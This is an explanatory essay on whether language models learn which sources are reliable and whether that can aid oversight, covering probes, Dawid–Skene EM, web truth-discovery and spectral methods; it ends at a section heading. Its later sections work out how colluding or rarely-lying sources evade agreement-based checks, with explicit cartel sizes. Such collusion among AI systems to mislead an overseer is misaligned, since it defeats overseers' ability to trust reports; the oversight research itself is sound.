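# Do Language Models Learn Which Sources Are Reliable, and Can That Be Used for Oversight?

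## What it would mean for a language model to know which sources are reliable

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write text and answer questions by processing a huge number of documents, most of them from the internet. The documents come from encyclopedias, newspapers, forums, novels and joke sites, and they often contradict each other. Researchers study whether a model learns which of these sources tend to be right, and what it does with that information. People rely on AI systems for answers they cannot check themselves, and a model's estimate of which sources are reliable might help them find false answers.

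Suppose a model's training text includes an encyclopedia article that dates the opening of a bridge to 1931, and forty posts on a rumour forum that give the year as 1913, nearly all of them copied from one early post. If the model has learned only which year appears most often beside the bridge's name, it will answer 1913 when a user asks when the bridge opened. To answer 1931, it needs something else, such as a tendency to learn more from encyclopedias than from rumour forums.

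*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) reports that Google's top results for the height of Mount Everest included 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. The most frequent figure was 29,035, but the survey takes Wikipedia's figure of 29,029 as the truth. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which use the language model Gemini to summarise a handful of search results, advised users to add glue to their pizza and to eat rocks. According to *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), Gemini had apparently treated joke posts on Reddit and articles from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* as serious.

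### How a model learns, and how researchers look inside it

Current language models are neural networks, which are made of layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one node affects the next. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the network through billions or trillions of examples. A language model's task is to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it, and after errors an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation more probable. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller dataset, such as medical reports or examples of helpful answers, chosen for a particular purpose.

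Pretraining data does not normally come with labels for true and false. The model is trained to predict the text as written, so correctly predicting that a forum post will give the wrong date, "1913", counts as much as predicting the right date, "1931", in an encyclopedia.

A prompt is the text that a user gives to the finished model. It can be just a question, or it can include whole documents, such as search results. A prompt does not change the model's weights. A source can reach a model through its training text or through a prompt, and the model might handle source reliability well in one case and badly in the other.

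As a prompt passes through the network, the nodes produce numbers, the activations. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the activations differ with every text, and researchers study them to find out what information the model has extracted. Their commonest tool is the probe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it as a classifier that learns to predict some property of the input from the activations. In the simplest version the prediction is

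ŷ = g(W*h* + b),

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer, W and b are numbers that the researcher fits on labelled examples, and g converts the result into a category or a score. To look for source reliability, a researcher could feed the model statements from news outlets that human raters have scored, record the activations, fit the probe on some of the outlets and test it on the rest.

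A successful probe shows that someone can read the property from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never draw on that information. A very flexible probe can also find patterns in noise, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels and compare the two. To test whether the model uses the property, they can delete the relevant component from the activations and check whether the model's answers change. A change is evidence of use, but the lack of one doesn't rule use out, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

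### Learning, representing and acting

Source reliability can affect a model at three points, and a model that succeeds at one may fail at the others.

*Learning more from reliable sources* happens during training. A model has internalized a document if it treats the document's content as true when answering later questions. It learns more from reliable sources if it internalizes the encyclopedia's date more readily than the forum's, even when the two dates occur equally often. *Taken out of context* (2023) argues that a model would need this ability because its training text may contain outdated, mistaken or dishonest statements about a subject, which conflict with accurate ones from better sources. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) proposes that a model could acquire the ability by first learning which kinds of document help it predict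 other documents, and then internalizing new documents of those kinds more strongly.

A model *represents reliability* if its activations encode an estimate of how reliable a source is. A probe might read the estimate, or the model might state it when a user asks it to rate the source.

A model *acts on the estimate* when the estimate affects its answer. Suppose a user pastes a claim and its source into the prompt. The model shows source discernment if it changes its answer more when the claim comes from a reliable source than when the same claim comes from an unreliable one.

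The bridge example shows that a model can have some of these abilities without others. Suppose the encyclopedia's date, 1931, also fits a railway timetable, a photograph's caption and an engineer's obituary elsewhere in the training text, while the forum's date, 1913, fits nothing outside the forum. Weights that help to predict all these documents will favour 1931. The encyclopedia has then influenced the model more than the forum has, but the model need not have estimated how reliable either source is. Without such estimates, it would have no basis for choosing between an encyclopedia article and a forum post that disagree about a different bridge mentioned nowhere else.

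A model may also rate a source as unreliable and still repeat its false claims. After training on hundreds of complaints about the forum, it may rate the forum two out of ten when asked. But if it learned the year 1913 from the forty posts before it was trained on the complaints, the training procedure has no step that goes back and corrects the date. A user who asks about the bridge without mentioning the forum will still get 1913.

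A model could also have a good estimate of a source's reliability and fail to apply it to a document in front of it. It might correctly describe a website as satirical when asked, yet repeat the site's joke as fact when the page appears in its search results. Ahdritz and Kleiman test for this gap by measuring separately whether a model can identify the better sources and whether it leaves the bad ones out of its answers. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes two faults behind poor source discernment, a wrong estimate of the source and a failure to apply the estimate when revising an answer. Correcting the first requires better information about sources, while correcting the second requires training or instructions that make the model use its estimates. Either fault could have led to the glue on the pizza, and the answer alone is not enough to tell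 which one did.

A model can favor reliable sources without estimating their reliability. If it always prefers the longer or more formal of two passages, it will choose an encyclopedia entry over a forum post nearly every time. An experimenter can detect this by keeping the claim and its wording fixed and changing only the name of the source.

### What reliability is not

A source's reliability is the share of its claims on a given kind of question that are true. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes a Google project that scored websites by the correctness of their facts. It uses a similar definition, the probability that a source gives the correct value for a fact, provided it gives any value. This condition separates accuracy from coverage, so a village archive that lists ten dates, all correct, scores higher than a portal that lists ten thousand dates,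 nine thousand of them correct.

Several other properties tend to accompany reliability, and a model could easily learn one of them in its place.

Popularity is the most obvious candidate. Search engines have long ranked pages partly by how many links lead to them. Dong and colleagues observe that most gossip sites rank high on this measure, although few people would call them reliable, while some little-visited sites are very accurate. In training text, popularity appears as repetition. Forty copies of one forum post provide no more evidence about the bridge than the original, but they give the model forty chances to learn the wrong year.

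An authoritative style also goes along with accuracy to some extent. Encyclopedias, court records and scientific papers share a sober tone, but that tone is easy to imitate. Satire imitates the form of a news report, and a fraudster can do the same. Style is also hard to separate from reliability in experiments. The documents that Ahdritz and Kleiman generated for their main test carry both a source's web address and its typical writing style, so a model could choose correctly using either.

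A source can be sincere and still be wrong about nearly everything in some field. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic vigilance*, a review of how people guard against misinformation, note that a speaker can mislead others by accident or on purpose. The forum post *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* imagines a language model that learned from vast amounts of church text and sincerely denies that the Earth goes round the Sun, because the Pope's announcements contradict it. Satirists, by contrast, knowingly write false stories but don't mean readers to believe them.

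Statistical work on conflicting sources has had to choose between these senses. Li and colleagues describe a model whose reliability parameter can mean the probability that a source asserts the truth, that it knows the truth and tells it, or only that it intends to tell it. The choice matters most when a source deceives deliberately. A source that answers ninety-nine trivial questions accurately and lies on one important question has a reliability of 99 per cent, and an overseer who knows only that figure will believe the lie.

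Lastly, a source may be reliable on only one topic. Suppose that a forum of railway enthusiasts is right about opening dates 98 per cent of the time and about local politics half of the time. If it posts equally often about both, its overall reliability is 74 per cent, which is far too low for the dates and far too high for the politics. Li and colleagues describe methods that avoid this problem by treating one website as several sources, according to the objects and attributes it describes. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of how models weigh scientific and spiritual testimony, also treats it as a core limitation of single-score ratings that a source's credibility depends on the particular claim. A model with one fixed number per source would therefore not know which topics a source is reliable on, even if every number were a correct average.

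### The oversight problem

Oversight means checking what an AI system says or does, which is straightforward when the checker can work out the right answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a paper on training and evaluating models without known answers, starts from the observation that good supervision is often unavailable for difficult tasks, especially when evaluating strong models. A programmer may not have time to read a long program written by an AI system, and a patient cannot judge a diagnosis. Training a model on the approval of people in this position rewards answers that look right to them, including some that are false.

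Such a checker wants a signal of which answers to distrust, and the signal does not need to be perfect. Suppose an AI system has given 1,000 answers, 100 of them are false, and an expert has time to examine 50. If the expert picks at random, the sample will contain about five false answers. If the expert instead examines the 50 answers that a signal ranks as most suspect, and 30 of those are false, the expert finds six times as many, even though the signal was wrong about the other 20. When no expert can settle the question, a warning can still lead someone to wait or run an experiment before acting on the answer.

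One way to get such a sign is to treat AI systems themselves as sources and estimate their reliability from outside. The overseer puts the same questions to several systems and estimates each one's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, without knowing the correct answers. *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* does this by extending the Dawid–Skene model, the standard statistical model of annotators who make mistakes, with language models in place of the human annotators. The approach needs only the systems' outputs, so it can work on commercial models whose weights are secret. Its obvious danger is the coherent error, a falsehood that several sources share. If every system learned the year 1913 from the same forum, they will all agree on it, and the overseer will mistake their agreement for accuracy.

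The other route is to read an estimate the model already holds. In *How do LLMs give truthful answers*, Owain Evans suggests, partly as speculation, that a model answering without step-by-step reasoning combines many human answers from its training text and gives more weight to those whose sources are associated with truthfulness. If this is right, something like an estimate of reliability already affects the answer, and an overseer might extract it with a probe or by asking the model. This is a special case of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model holds internally and may not report. Unlike asking, a probe does not depend on the model's honesty.

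Reading a reliability estimate from inside the model requires more of the model than the outside route does. The model has to represent reliability, though it need not act on it, since the overseer can do that instead. Learning successfully from good sources would not be enough, because that improves the answers without marking the bad ones. The overseer also has to connect the estimate for a source to a particular answer. A low estimate for the rumour forum describes the people who post there, but the overseer wants to judge a sentence that an AI system has just written. In the bridge example, the estimate helps only if the activations still contain some trace of the forum and its poor record when the model writes "1913".

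## Estimating truth and accuracy together without labels

The simplest way to settle a conflict between sources is majority voting, which accepts the most common answer. It needs no information about the sources, and it is usually more accurate than trusting one of them at random. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) asked 376 people to rate the probability of the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them false. A typical person's ratings fell on the correct side of 50 per cent for about 62 per cent of the claims. The majority of ten or more people was right about 70 per cent of the time.

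Majority voting is flawed because it counts every vote equally. Kasneci, Van Gael and colleagues point out in *CoBayes* that most people in a crowd may not know that Barack Obama has won a Grammy Award, so the few who do will be outvoted. Suppose that one source is right 95 per cent of the time, four others are right 60 per cent of the time, and all four contradict the first on a yes/no question. If the sources err independently, the first source has a 79 per cent chance of being right, but majority voting chooses the other four's answer.

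If we knew how accurate each source was, we could give more weight to the more accurate ones. Measuring accuracy normally requires labels, which are known answers to the questions. Truth discovery methods work without labels by estimating the answers and each source's accuracy together, from the pattern of agreement among the sources.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard model comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record when nobody knows the true condition. In one of their datasets, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery. Researchers have since applied the model to astronomical images, laboratory tests and the work of paid online annotators.

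The model assumes that each question has one true answer, which nobody observes. The true answer is k for a share πₖ of all questions. Each source j has an error table, whose entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that the source answers l when the truth is k. The table can show a bias that a single accuracy figure would not, such as that of a doctor who often diagnoses healthy patients as ill but rarely misses an ill one.

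Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, fitted a model of this kind to the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists independently judged whether each X-ray showed thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. This was the estimated error table for reader 2:

| True state | Reader 2 reports thickening | Reader 2 reports none |
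|---|---|---|
| Thickening | 64.4% | 35.6% |
| No thickening | 3.5% | 96.5% |

The model also assumes that the sources err independently of each other once the true answer is given. The probability of all the observed answers together, called the likelihood, is then

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ),

where yᵢⱼ is source j's answer to question i. For each question, the formula goes through the possible true answers. It multiplies the frequency of each one by the probability that every source would then have answered as it did, and adds up the results. The likelihood is the product of these sums over all questions. The analyst looks for the frequencies and error tables that make it as large as possible.

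Dawid and Skene estimated the true answers and each source's accuracy with expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the accuracies. EM starts from a rough guess at the true answers, for which most analysts use the majority vote.

The maximization step scores the sources against the current guesses about the true answers. If the true answer to a question has an 80 per cent chance of being k, the question counts as 0.8 of a question with that answer. The new value of θⱼ(k, l) is the share of questions with true answer k, counted this way, to which source j answered l.

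The expectation step uses these scores to revise the guesses. By Bayes' rule, the probability that question i has the true answer k is

πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / Σₘ πₘ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(m, yᵢⱼ),

where m in the denominator runs over all the possible answers. The procedure repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

In the X-ray data, the error tables help distinguish men whose vote counts are the same. Walter and Irwig estimated that 5.4 per cent of the men had thickening. Readers 1 and 3 each raised a false alarm on about 1 per cent of the clear X-rays and missed about a quarter of the true cases. For 23 men, only reader 1 reported thickening. Under the model, the probability of this pattern is 0.054 × 0.765 × 0.356 × 0.251 = 0.0037 together with real thickening, and 0.946 × 0.011 × 0.965 × 0.990 = 0.0099 without it. Each of these men therefore had a 27 per cent chance of having thickening. For another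 59 men, only reader 2 reported thickening, and the same calculation gives a chance of 6 per cent. Majority voting would classify all 82 men as healthy, even though the 23 have more reason to come back for a second X-ray.

EM has two practical weaknesses. Each round raises the likelihood, but it can stop at a local maximum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, note that this often happens and that a poor initial guess can lead to a poor result. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, observe that EM also tends to produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Such values are rarely plausible, since a 0 can mean that an annotator never makes a certain mistake. Their software avoids these extremes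 with a prior, an assumption that it combines with the data. By default, the prior has roughly the weight of eight imaginary ratings for each row of an error table, 60 per cent of them correct.

### A worked example with three sources

Suppose that sources A, B and C answer a long list of yes/no questions. Half of the true answers are "yes", each source is as accurate on those as on the others, and the sources err independently. An analyst who has no labels can still count how often each pair agrees:

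- A and B agree on 74 per cent of the questions.
- A and C agree on 66 per cent.
- B and C agree on 62 per cent.

Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are pᵢ and pⱼ, this happens with probability pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ), which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

The quantity 2p − 1 measures a source's edge over guessing. It is 1 for a perfect source, 0 for a coin flip and −1 for a source that is always wrong. The three agreement rates give

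- edge of A × edge of B = 0.48
- edge of A × edge of C = 0.32
- edge of B × edge of C = 0.24

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the last gives the square of A's edge: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. A's edge is therefore 0.8, and its accuracy is 90 per cent. The same steps give B an edge of 0.6 and an accuracy of 80 per cent, and C an edge of 0.4 and an accuracy of 70 per cent.

Once the analyst has the accuracies, they can weight the votes. The correct weight for a source with accuracy p is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.20 for A, 1.39 for B and 0.85 for C. The analyst adds up the weights on each side, and the difference between the two sums is the log-odds that the side with the larger sum is right. When B and C contradict A, their combined weight is 2.23 against A's 2.20, so the probability that they are right is only 51 per cent.

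| Who agrees | Share of questions | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 51% | 99% |
| A and B, against C | 23% | 94% |
| A and C, against B | 15% | 84% |
| B and C, against A | 11% | 51% |

In this example the weights show which majority answers are least reliable, though they never overturn the majority. Out of 1,000 questions, the majority will be wrong on about 98. Of these errors, 54 fall among the 110 questions on which B and C outvote A, so an expert who checked only those 110 would find more than half of the errors. If C's accuracy were 65 per cent instead of 70, A's vote would outweigh B's and C's combined.

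EM reaches the same accuracies more slowly. If it starts with the majority vote as its guess at the truth, its first estimates are 89 per cent for A, 85 for B and 77 for C. The estimates for B and C are too high because each source is scored against a majority vote that includes its own vote. The next round gives 88, 82 and 72 per cent, and further rounds approach 90, 80 and 70.

### The conditions for a correct estimate

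The calculation needs at least three sources. If the analyst had only A and B, the product of their edges would still be 0.48, but this fits accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent, 100 and 74 per cent, or about 85 per cent for both. Walter and Irwig compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies in the data, for sources whose error rates may differ between the "yes" and "no" questions. With R sources, there are 2R + 1 unknowns and 2ᴿ − 1 frequencies. Two sources therefore give only three frequencies to estimate five unknowns, while three sources give enough, with seven of each.

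All three sources must also carry some information. If C answered every question by flipping a coin, it would agree with each of A and B half the time. Two of the three products would then be zero, and the analyst would again have only one equation for A and B.

The sources must be better than chance on average. Accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent produce edges of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, whose pairwise products are again 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so three sources that are usually wrong can agree exactly as often as three that are usually right. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, describe the same ambiguity in the Dawid–Skene model, which has a cooperative solution and an adversarial one. Asking more questions does not show which solution is correct. The analyst must either assume that most sources try to tell the truth, with some success, or obtain a few labels.

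The sample must also be large enough. Suppose there are only 100 questions, and B and C happen to agree on 57 of them instead of the expected 62, a deviation of about one standard error. The product of their edges falls from 0.24 to 0.14, and the formula gives A an impossible accuracy of 102 per cent. With 10,000 questions, the standard error of the agreement rate is half a percentage point.

The most demanding condition is that sources make errors independently. On questions where the true answer is "yes", learning that A was wrong should not make it any more likely that B was wrong. Accurate sources can still agree more often than chance, because each is usually right. Independence is hard to satisfy on the internet, where sources read and copy each other.

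### From annotators to websites

The anaesthetists in Dawid and Skene's study all rated the same patients on the same scale, whereas websites cover different subjects, and a question such as where a person was born can have thousands of possible answers. Two methods for websites still alternate between estimating accuracy and estimating the truth, but they simplify the error table.

Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published TruthFinder in 2008. It defines a website's trustworthiness as the average confidence of the facts the site provides, and it calculates a fact's confidence from the trustworthiness of the sites that provide it. In the basic formula, a fact is false only if every site that states it is wrong, so a fact from two sites with a trustworthiness of 0.9 each has a confidence of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. TruthFinder gives every site the same starting score, then recalculates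 the fact and site scores in turn until they settle.

Yin, Han and Yu added two corrections to the basic formula. The first raises confidence in a value when similar values appear and lowers it when conflicting values appear, so a book listing with an author's initials supports a listing with the full name. The second is a damping factor that reduces confidence in all facts, because websites copy from each other and the basic formula treats them as independent.

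Google's Knowledge-Based Trust uses an explicit probability model. If a website has accuracy A, and a question has one true answer and n false ones, the model assumes that the site gives the true answer with probability A and each false answer with probability (1 − A)/n. A site's vote then has the weight

ln(nA / (1 − A)).

Because the formula includes n, the number of possible false answers, agreement counts for much more than it does on yes/no questions. In an example from Dong and colleagues, four web pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. Each page is 60 per cent accurate, and there are ten possible false answers. Each vote therefore has a weight of ln 15, or about 2.7, and the probability that Obama is American is 99.5 per cent. With only one possible false answer, the same votes would give 69 per cent. The difference depends on the assumption that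 wrong sites scatter across the ten false answers. If many sites shared the same false answer, the formula would favour it just as strongly as it favours a true one.

The Google team also had to account for extraction errors, because software read the facts off the pages. Sixteen extraction programs collected 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion pages and introduced far more errors than the pages contained. In the nationality example, four pages give "USA" and two give "Kenya", but five programs of uneven quality produce twelve readings of each. The model therefore estimates the programs' error rates together with the sites' accuracy. If only the poor programs extract "Kenya" from a page, the model treats it as a misreading and hardly lowers the page's score.

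The method scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. Dong and colleagues drew 100 websites at random from those that scored above 0.9 and checked ten facts from each by hand. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy, and only 20 of these had a score above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's link-based measure of popularity. Most of the other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, as when a site about Hindi films repeatedly states that a film's language is Hindi, and none failed because its facts were false. The method also placed all 15 gossip sites from a published list in the bottom half of its ranking, despite their popularity.

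These checks are encouraging but narrow. The sample of 100 contained only high-scoring sites, so it cannot show how many accurate sites received low scores. A larger test compared the model's estimates for individual claims with Freebase, a database of facts, using a measure on which 1 means that every true claim ranks above every false one. The model scored 0.44 when every website started with an assumed accuracy of 80 per cent, and 0.69 when Dong and colleagues used Freebase to help set the starting accuracies. Using Freebase as the answer key too may have inflated the second score, but the gap suggests that the method works much better when some answers are known.

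### Copying and shared errors

Suppose that C stops doing its own research and copies every answer from B. A and B still agree on 74 per cent of the questions, so A and C also agree on 74 per cent, and B and C agree on everything. The products of the edges become 0.48, 0.48 and 1. The square of A's edge is then 0.48 × 0.48 / 1 = 0.23, which gives an estimated accuracy of 74 per cent for A. The estimates for B and C are both 100 per cent.

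A is still right 90 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent, but the method now ranks B above A. It accepts B's answer to every question and treats it as certain. When the two disagree, A is right in 69 per cent of cases, so the analyst would do better to discard the method and follow A.

The X-ray results may contain the same mistake. Reader 2 had the highest estimated error rates, and Walter and Irwig note that this reader may have been less accurate. But they add that the figures are also consistent with readers 1 and 3 making the same errors, in which case reader 2 looks worst because he or she judged independently while the other two agreed with each other. Doctors with similar training could easily misjudge the same patients without consulting each other.

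With only three sources, an analyst cannot tell whether they err independently, because three accuracies can reproduce the three agreement rates exactly. Adding a fourth source, D, makes a test possible. Suppose D is independent and has an accuracy of 75 per cent, and so an edge of 0.5. The analyst splits the four sources into two pairs, calculates 2 × agreement − 1 for each pair, and multiplies the two numbers. If all four sources err independently, each of the three possible splits gives the product of the four edges, 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.096. If C copies B, the results differ, because pairing A with D and B with C gives 0.40, while the other two splits give 0.144.

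The mismatch proves that some of the errors are not independent, but it does not identify which sources' errors are related. The same numbers would arise if B and C were both perfect and A and D shared many of their mistakes. To choose between these explanations, an analyst needs outside knowledge, such as a few labels, the sources' publication dates, or evidence of which sources read which others.

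Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava proposed a way to find copiers in 2009, several years before the Google project. Their method uses shared mistakes, which are much stronger evidence of copying than shared true answers. Suppose two sources are each 80 per cent accurate and each question has ten possible false answers. If the sources are independent, both give the true answer to 64 per cent of the questions and the same false answer to only 0.4 per cent. If one copies everything from the other, these figures rise to 80 and 20 per cent. A shared true answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.25, while a shared false answer multiplies them by 50. On yes/no questions, which have only one false answer, a shared false answer multiplies the odds by five.

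The method can count shared mistakes only after identifying which answers are false, so in each round it estimates the true answers, the accuracy of the sources and the probability that each source copies from another together. It then gives less weight to votes that are probably copies.

The bridge example from the introduction shows why detecting copies matters. Suppose an encyclopedia is right 99 per cent of the time, posts on the rumour forum are right 30 per cent of the time, and a date has ten plausible wrong values. The formula for websites then gives the encyclopedia's vote for 1931 a weight of 6.9 and each forum post's vote for 1913 a weight of 1.5. Five independent posts would outvote the encyclopedia, and the forum has forty. If the method recognises 39 of them as copies, the forum's total vote falls to about 1.5. However, comparing every source with every other takes a lot of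 computation, and Dong and colleagues wrote in 2015 that copy detection for billions of web sources remained an open problem.

Sources that rely on the same evidence can make the same errors without copying each other. Stinson and colleagues measured the effects of this in their experiment with 376 people, for which they had the true answers. They used EM to fit a model of each person's rating habits, as Dawid and Skene did, but with graded probabilities instead of yes/no votes. The model used no labels, and with 50 or more ratings per claim it classified about 83 per cent of the claims correctly, compared with about 70 per cent for majority voting. It did as well as a method that learned each person's biases from 600 labelled claims.

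The probabilities were much less trustworthy than the verdicts. The model was overconfident because it treated the ratings as independent evidence, when many people had drawn on the same facts and misconceptions. Stinson and colleagues could correct this, but only with a set of 100 or fewer claims whose answers they knew. The uncorrected probabilities may still help an overseer rank answers by how suspicious they are, but they would be a poor basis for deciding that an answer is safe to act on.

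### Hard questions and specialised sources

Errors can also coincide because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that every source is always right on the easy half of the questions and right 60 per cent of the time on the hard half, so each has an overall accuracy of 80 per cent. The sources never communicate, but their mistakes all fall on the hard questions, so any two of them agree 76 per cent of the time instead of the 68 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The formula from the worked example then gives each an accuracy of 86 per cent. This error is largest and most harmful on the hard questions, where the analyst will be far too confident.

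Han and colleagues tested whether this problem occurs in real data. In one dataset, five dentists each examined the same set of about 4,000 X-rays for early signs of tooth decay. Han and colleagues fitted the Dawid–Skene model to these ratings, used it to generate artificial sets of ratings, and compared these with the real ones. If a model describes the data well, the real ratings should look like a typical artificial set.

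The model reproduced how often each dentist reported decay, but not how many dentists reported decay in each X-ray. The artificial ratings contained more split decisions than the real ones. Fewer than one in 1,000 artificial datasets matched the real one on this measure.

The remedy is to model the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of each source, as examiners in educational testing have long done for students. In the simplest version, the log-odds that a source answers correctly equal its ability minus the question's difficulty. Han and colleagues also tried versions with a discrimination term, which sets how sharply a question separates able from less able sources, and a guessing term, which sets a minimum chance of success. Adding difficulty alone was enough for the model to pass both checks on the dental data.

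In another dataset, nearly 200 online workers had judged whether one sentence follows from the other in about 3,000 pairs. Here, however, none of the 18 models that Han and colleagues tried matched the number of positive votes per pair. The checks also compare a model only with the ratings, so a model can reproduce every pattern of agreement among five dentists and still be wrong about which teeth are decaying.

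The same question can be harder for some sources than for others, as with the railway enthusiasts who know opening dates but not local politics. Kasneci and colleagues allowed for this in CoBayes, a system that collects people's true-or-false judgments about statements in a database. It describes each person and each statement by a list of numbers, and multiplies the two lists to estimate how likely the person is to be right about the statement. Someone who judges statements about music well therefore gets more weight on whether Obama won a Grammy, even if most of the crowd disagrees. CoBayes also links statements by logical rules. If people confirm that a town is in a region and that the region is in a country, CoBayes raises the probability that the town is in the country, even if nobody has rated that statement.

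Estimating a separate accuracy for every source and topic makes each estimate less certain, because the same answers are spread over many more unknowns. To address this, Knowledge-Based Trust pools a page with others from the same website when the page provides too few facts to score.

### Spectral methods and coordinated liars

Spectral methods, which use the mathematics of matrices, avoid EM's dependence on an initial guess. Parisi and colleagues begin with the covariance between each pair of sources, a measure of how strongly their answers rise and fall together. For yes/no questions and independent errors, they prove that the covariance of two different sources i and j is

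(1 − b²) × (edge of i) × (edge of j),

where b is the difference between the share of questions whose true answer is "yes" and the share whose true answer is "no". The edge here uses balanced accuracy, the average of a source's accuracy on the two kinds of question.

In the worked example b is zero, so the covariances are again 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The analyst arranges the covariances in a square matrix and fills in the diagonal so that every entry is a product of two edges, up to the common factor. This matrix has a single dominant direction, the leading eigenvector, whose entries are proportional to the edges, here 0.8 : 0.6 : 0.4. A computer can find it in one standard calculation. An analyst who does not know b cannot recover the accuracies from these proportions, but can rank the sources from best to worst. Reversing the sign of every entry gives an equally valid eigenvector, so the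 analyst must again assume that most sources are better than chance.

Parisi and colleagues tested the ranking on 100 simulated sources that answered 600 questions, with accuracies between 30 and 80 per cent. In at least 80 per cent of the runs, the source with the largest entry in the eigenvector was the most accurate. They also weighted each source's vote by its entry and used the result as the initial guess for EM. On 17 real datasets, with 33 machine-learning programs as the sources, EM was at least as accurate from this starting point as from the majority vote. In some of these datasets, many programs made identical errors, so the mathematical guarantee no longer applied.

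The same approach shows precisely what happens when sources conspire. Parisi and colleagues imagine a cartel whose members ignore the truth and all try to give the answers on a secret list. The covariance matrix then has two important directions instead of one, because the truth makes the honest sources agree with each other and the list makes the cartel's members agree with each other. If the list is unrelated to the truth, the spectral method follows whichever direction is stronger. The strength of the honest direction is proportional to the sum of the squared edges of the honest sources. The cartel's strength is calculated the same way, except that its members' edges measure how faithfully they follow the list.

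As long as the honest direction is stronger than the cartel's, the spectral method, unlike majority voting, is almost unaffected by the cartel. In the simulations, a cartel of 20 per cent left the spectral method nearly perfect but seriously damaged majority voting. Both methods failed once the cartel was large enough.

How large a cartel must be to mislead the spectral method depends on how closely its members follow their secret list. An honest source with an accuracy of 70 per cent has an edge of 0.4 and contributes 0.16 to the strength of the honest direction. A member that follows the list perfectly contributes 1 to the strength of the cartel's direction. Among 100 sources of these two types, 14 cartel members therefore have a combined strength of 14, against 13.76 for the 86 honest sources. The spectral method would then follow the secret list and be right only half of the time. Majority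 voting would be hardly affected, because 14 votes rarely overturn the lead that 86 fairly accurate sources give to the truth. The spectral method gives more weight to sources that agree closely with others, which usually makes it better than majority voting but also makes it more vulnerable to a cartel, whose members agree most closely of all.

Estimation is even harder when most sources are adversarial, a case Han and colleagues describe as an open problem. They can exclude the adversarial solution by requiring every source to be better than chance, but they warn against doing so when the data mix honest and adversarial sources.

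Even a small group can escape detection if it lies rarely. Suppose five sources, each 90 per cent accurate, answer 999 questions honestly and independently but agree to tell the same lie on one more. The lie changes the agreement rate of any pair by at most 0.1 percentage points, while chance alone moves it by more than one point, so no test based on these rates will detect the lie. On the question they lie about, the five votes have a combined weight of 11, and the method will give odds of about 59,000 to one that the lie is true.

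## Why predicting text could teach a model who is reliable

If a language model learns which sources are reliable, it does so because this helps it predict text. Nobody gives it a table of which source gave which answer, and pretraining has no step that estimates accuracies as EM does. But sources differ in accuracy, and their text carries cues to where it comes from. A model that uses these cues to estimate a source's accuracy can better predict what the source will claim next. Training changes the weights to improve prediction, so it should favour weights that pick up these cues and use them.

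A simple example shows how much a model's predictions can improve when it distinguishes reliable sources from unreliable ones. Training scores a prediction by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit and a probability of one quarter gives two. Suppose two websites answer yes/no questions equally often, and half of the true answers are "yes". One site is right 95 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. A predictor given the true answers and the identity of the site has an average loss of 0.29 bits on the first site and 1 bit on the second, or 0.64 bits overall. A predictor given only the true answers has to assign each of them a probability of 72.5 per cent to minimise its loss, which is then 0.85 bits.

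| What the predictor knows | Average loss per claim |
|---|---|
| Neither the true answer nor the site | 1 bit |
| The site only | 1 bit |
| The true answer only | 0.85 bits |
| Both | 0.64 bits |

If a model has no idea which answer is correct, it cannot predict which answer will appear even on an accurate site, so knowing the site does not help. A model therefore gains nothing from tracking reliability until it has learned some facts.

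A web address or writing style may identify the site. Earlier claims on the same page can also help, provided the model knows whether they are true. If a page is equally likely to come from either site and its first claim is false, the chance that it comes from the accurate site drops to 9 per cent, and the next claim has a 54 per cent chance of being true. If the first three claims are instead true, the chance that the page comes from the accurate site rises to 87 per cent, and the next claim has an 89 per cent chance of being true.

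### Separate beliefs or one shared truth

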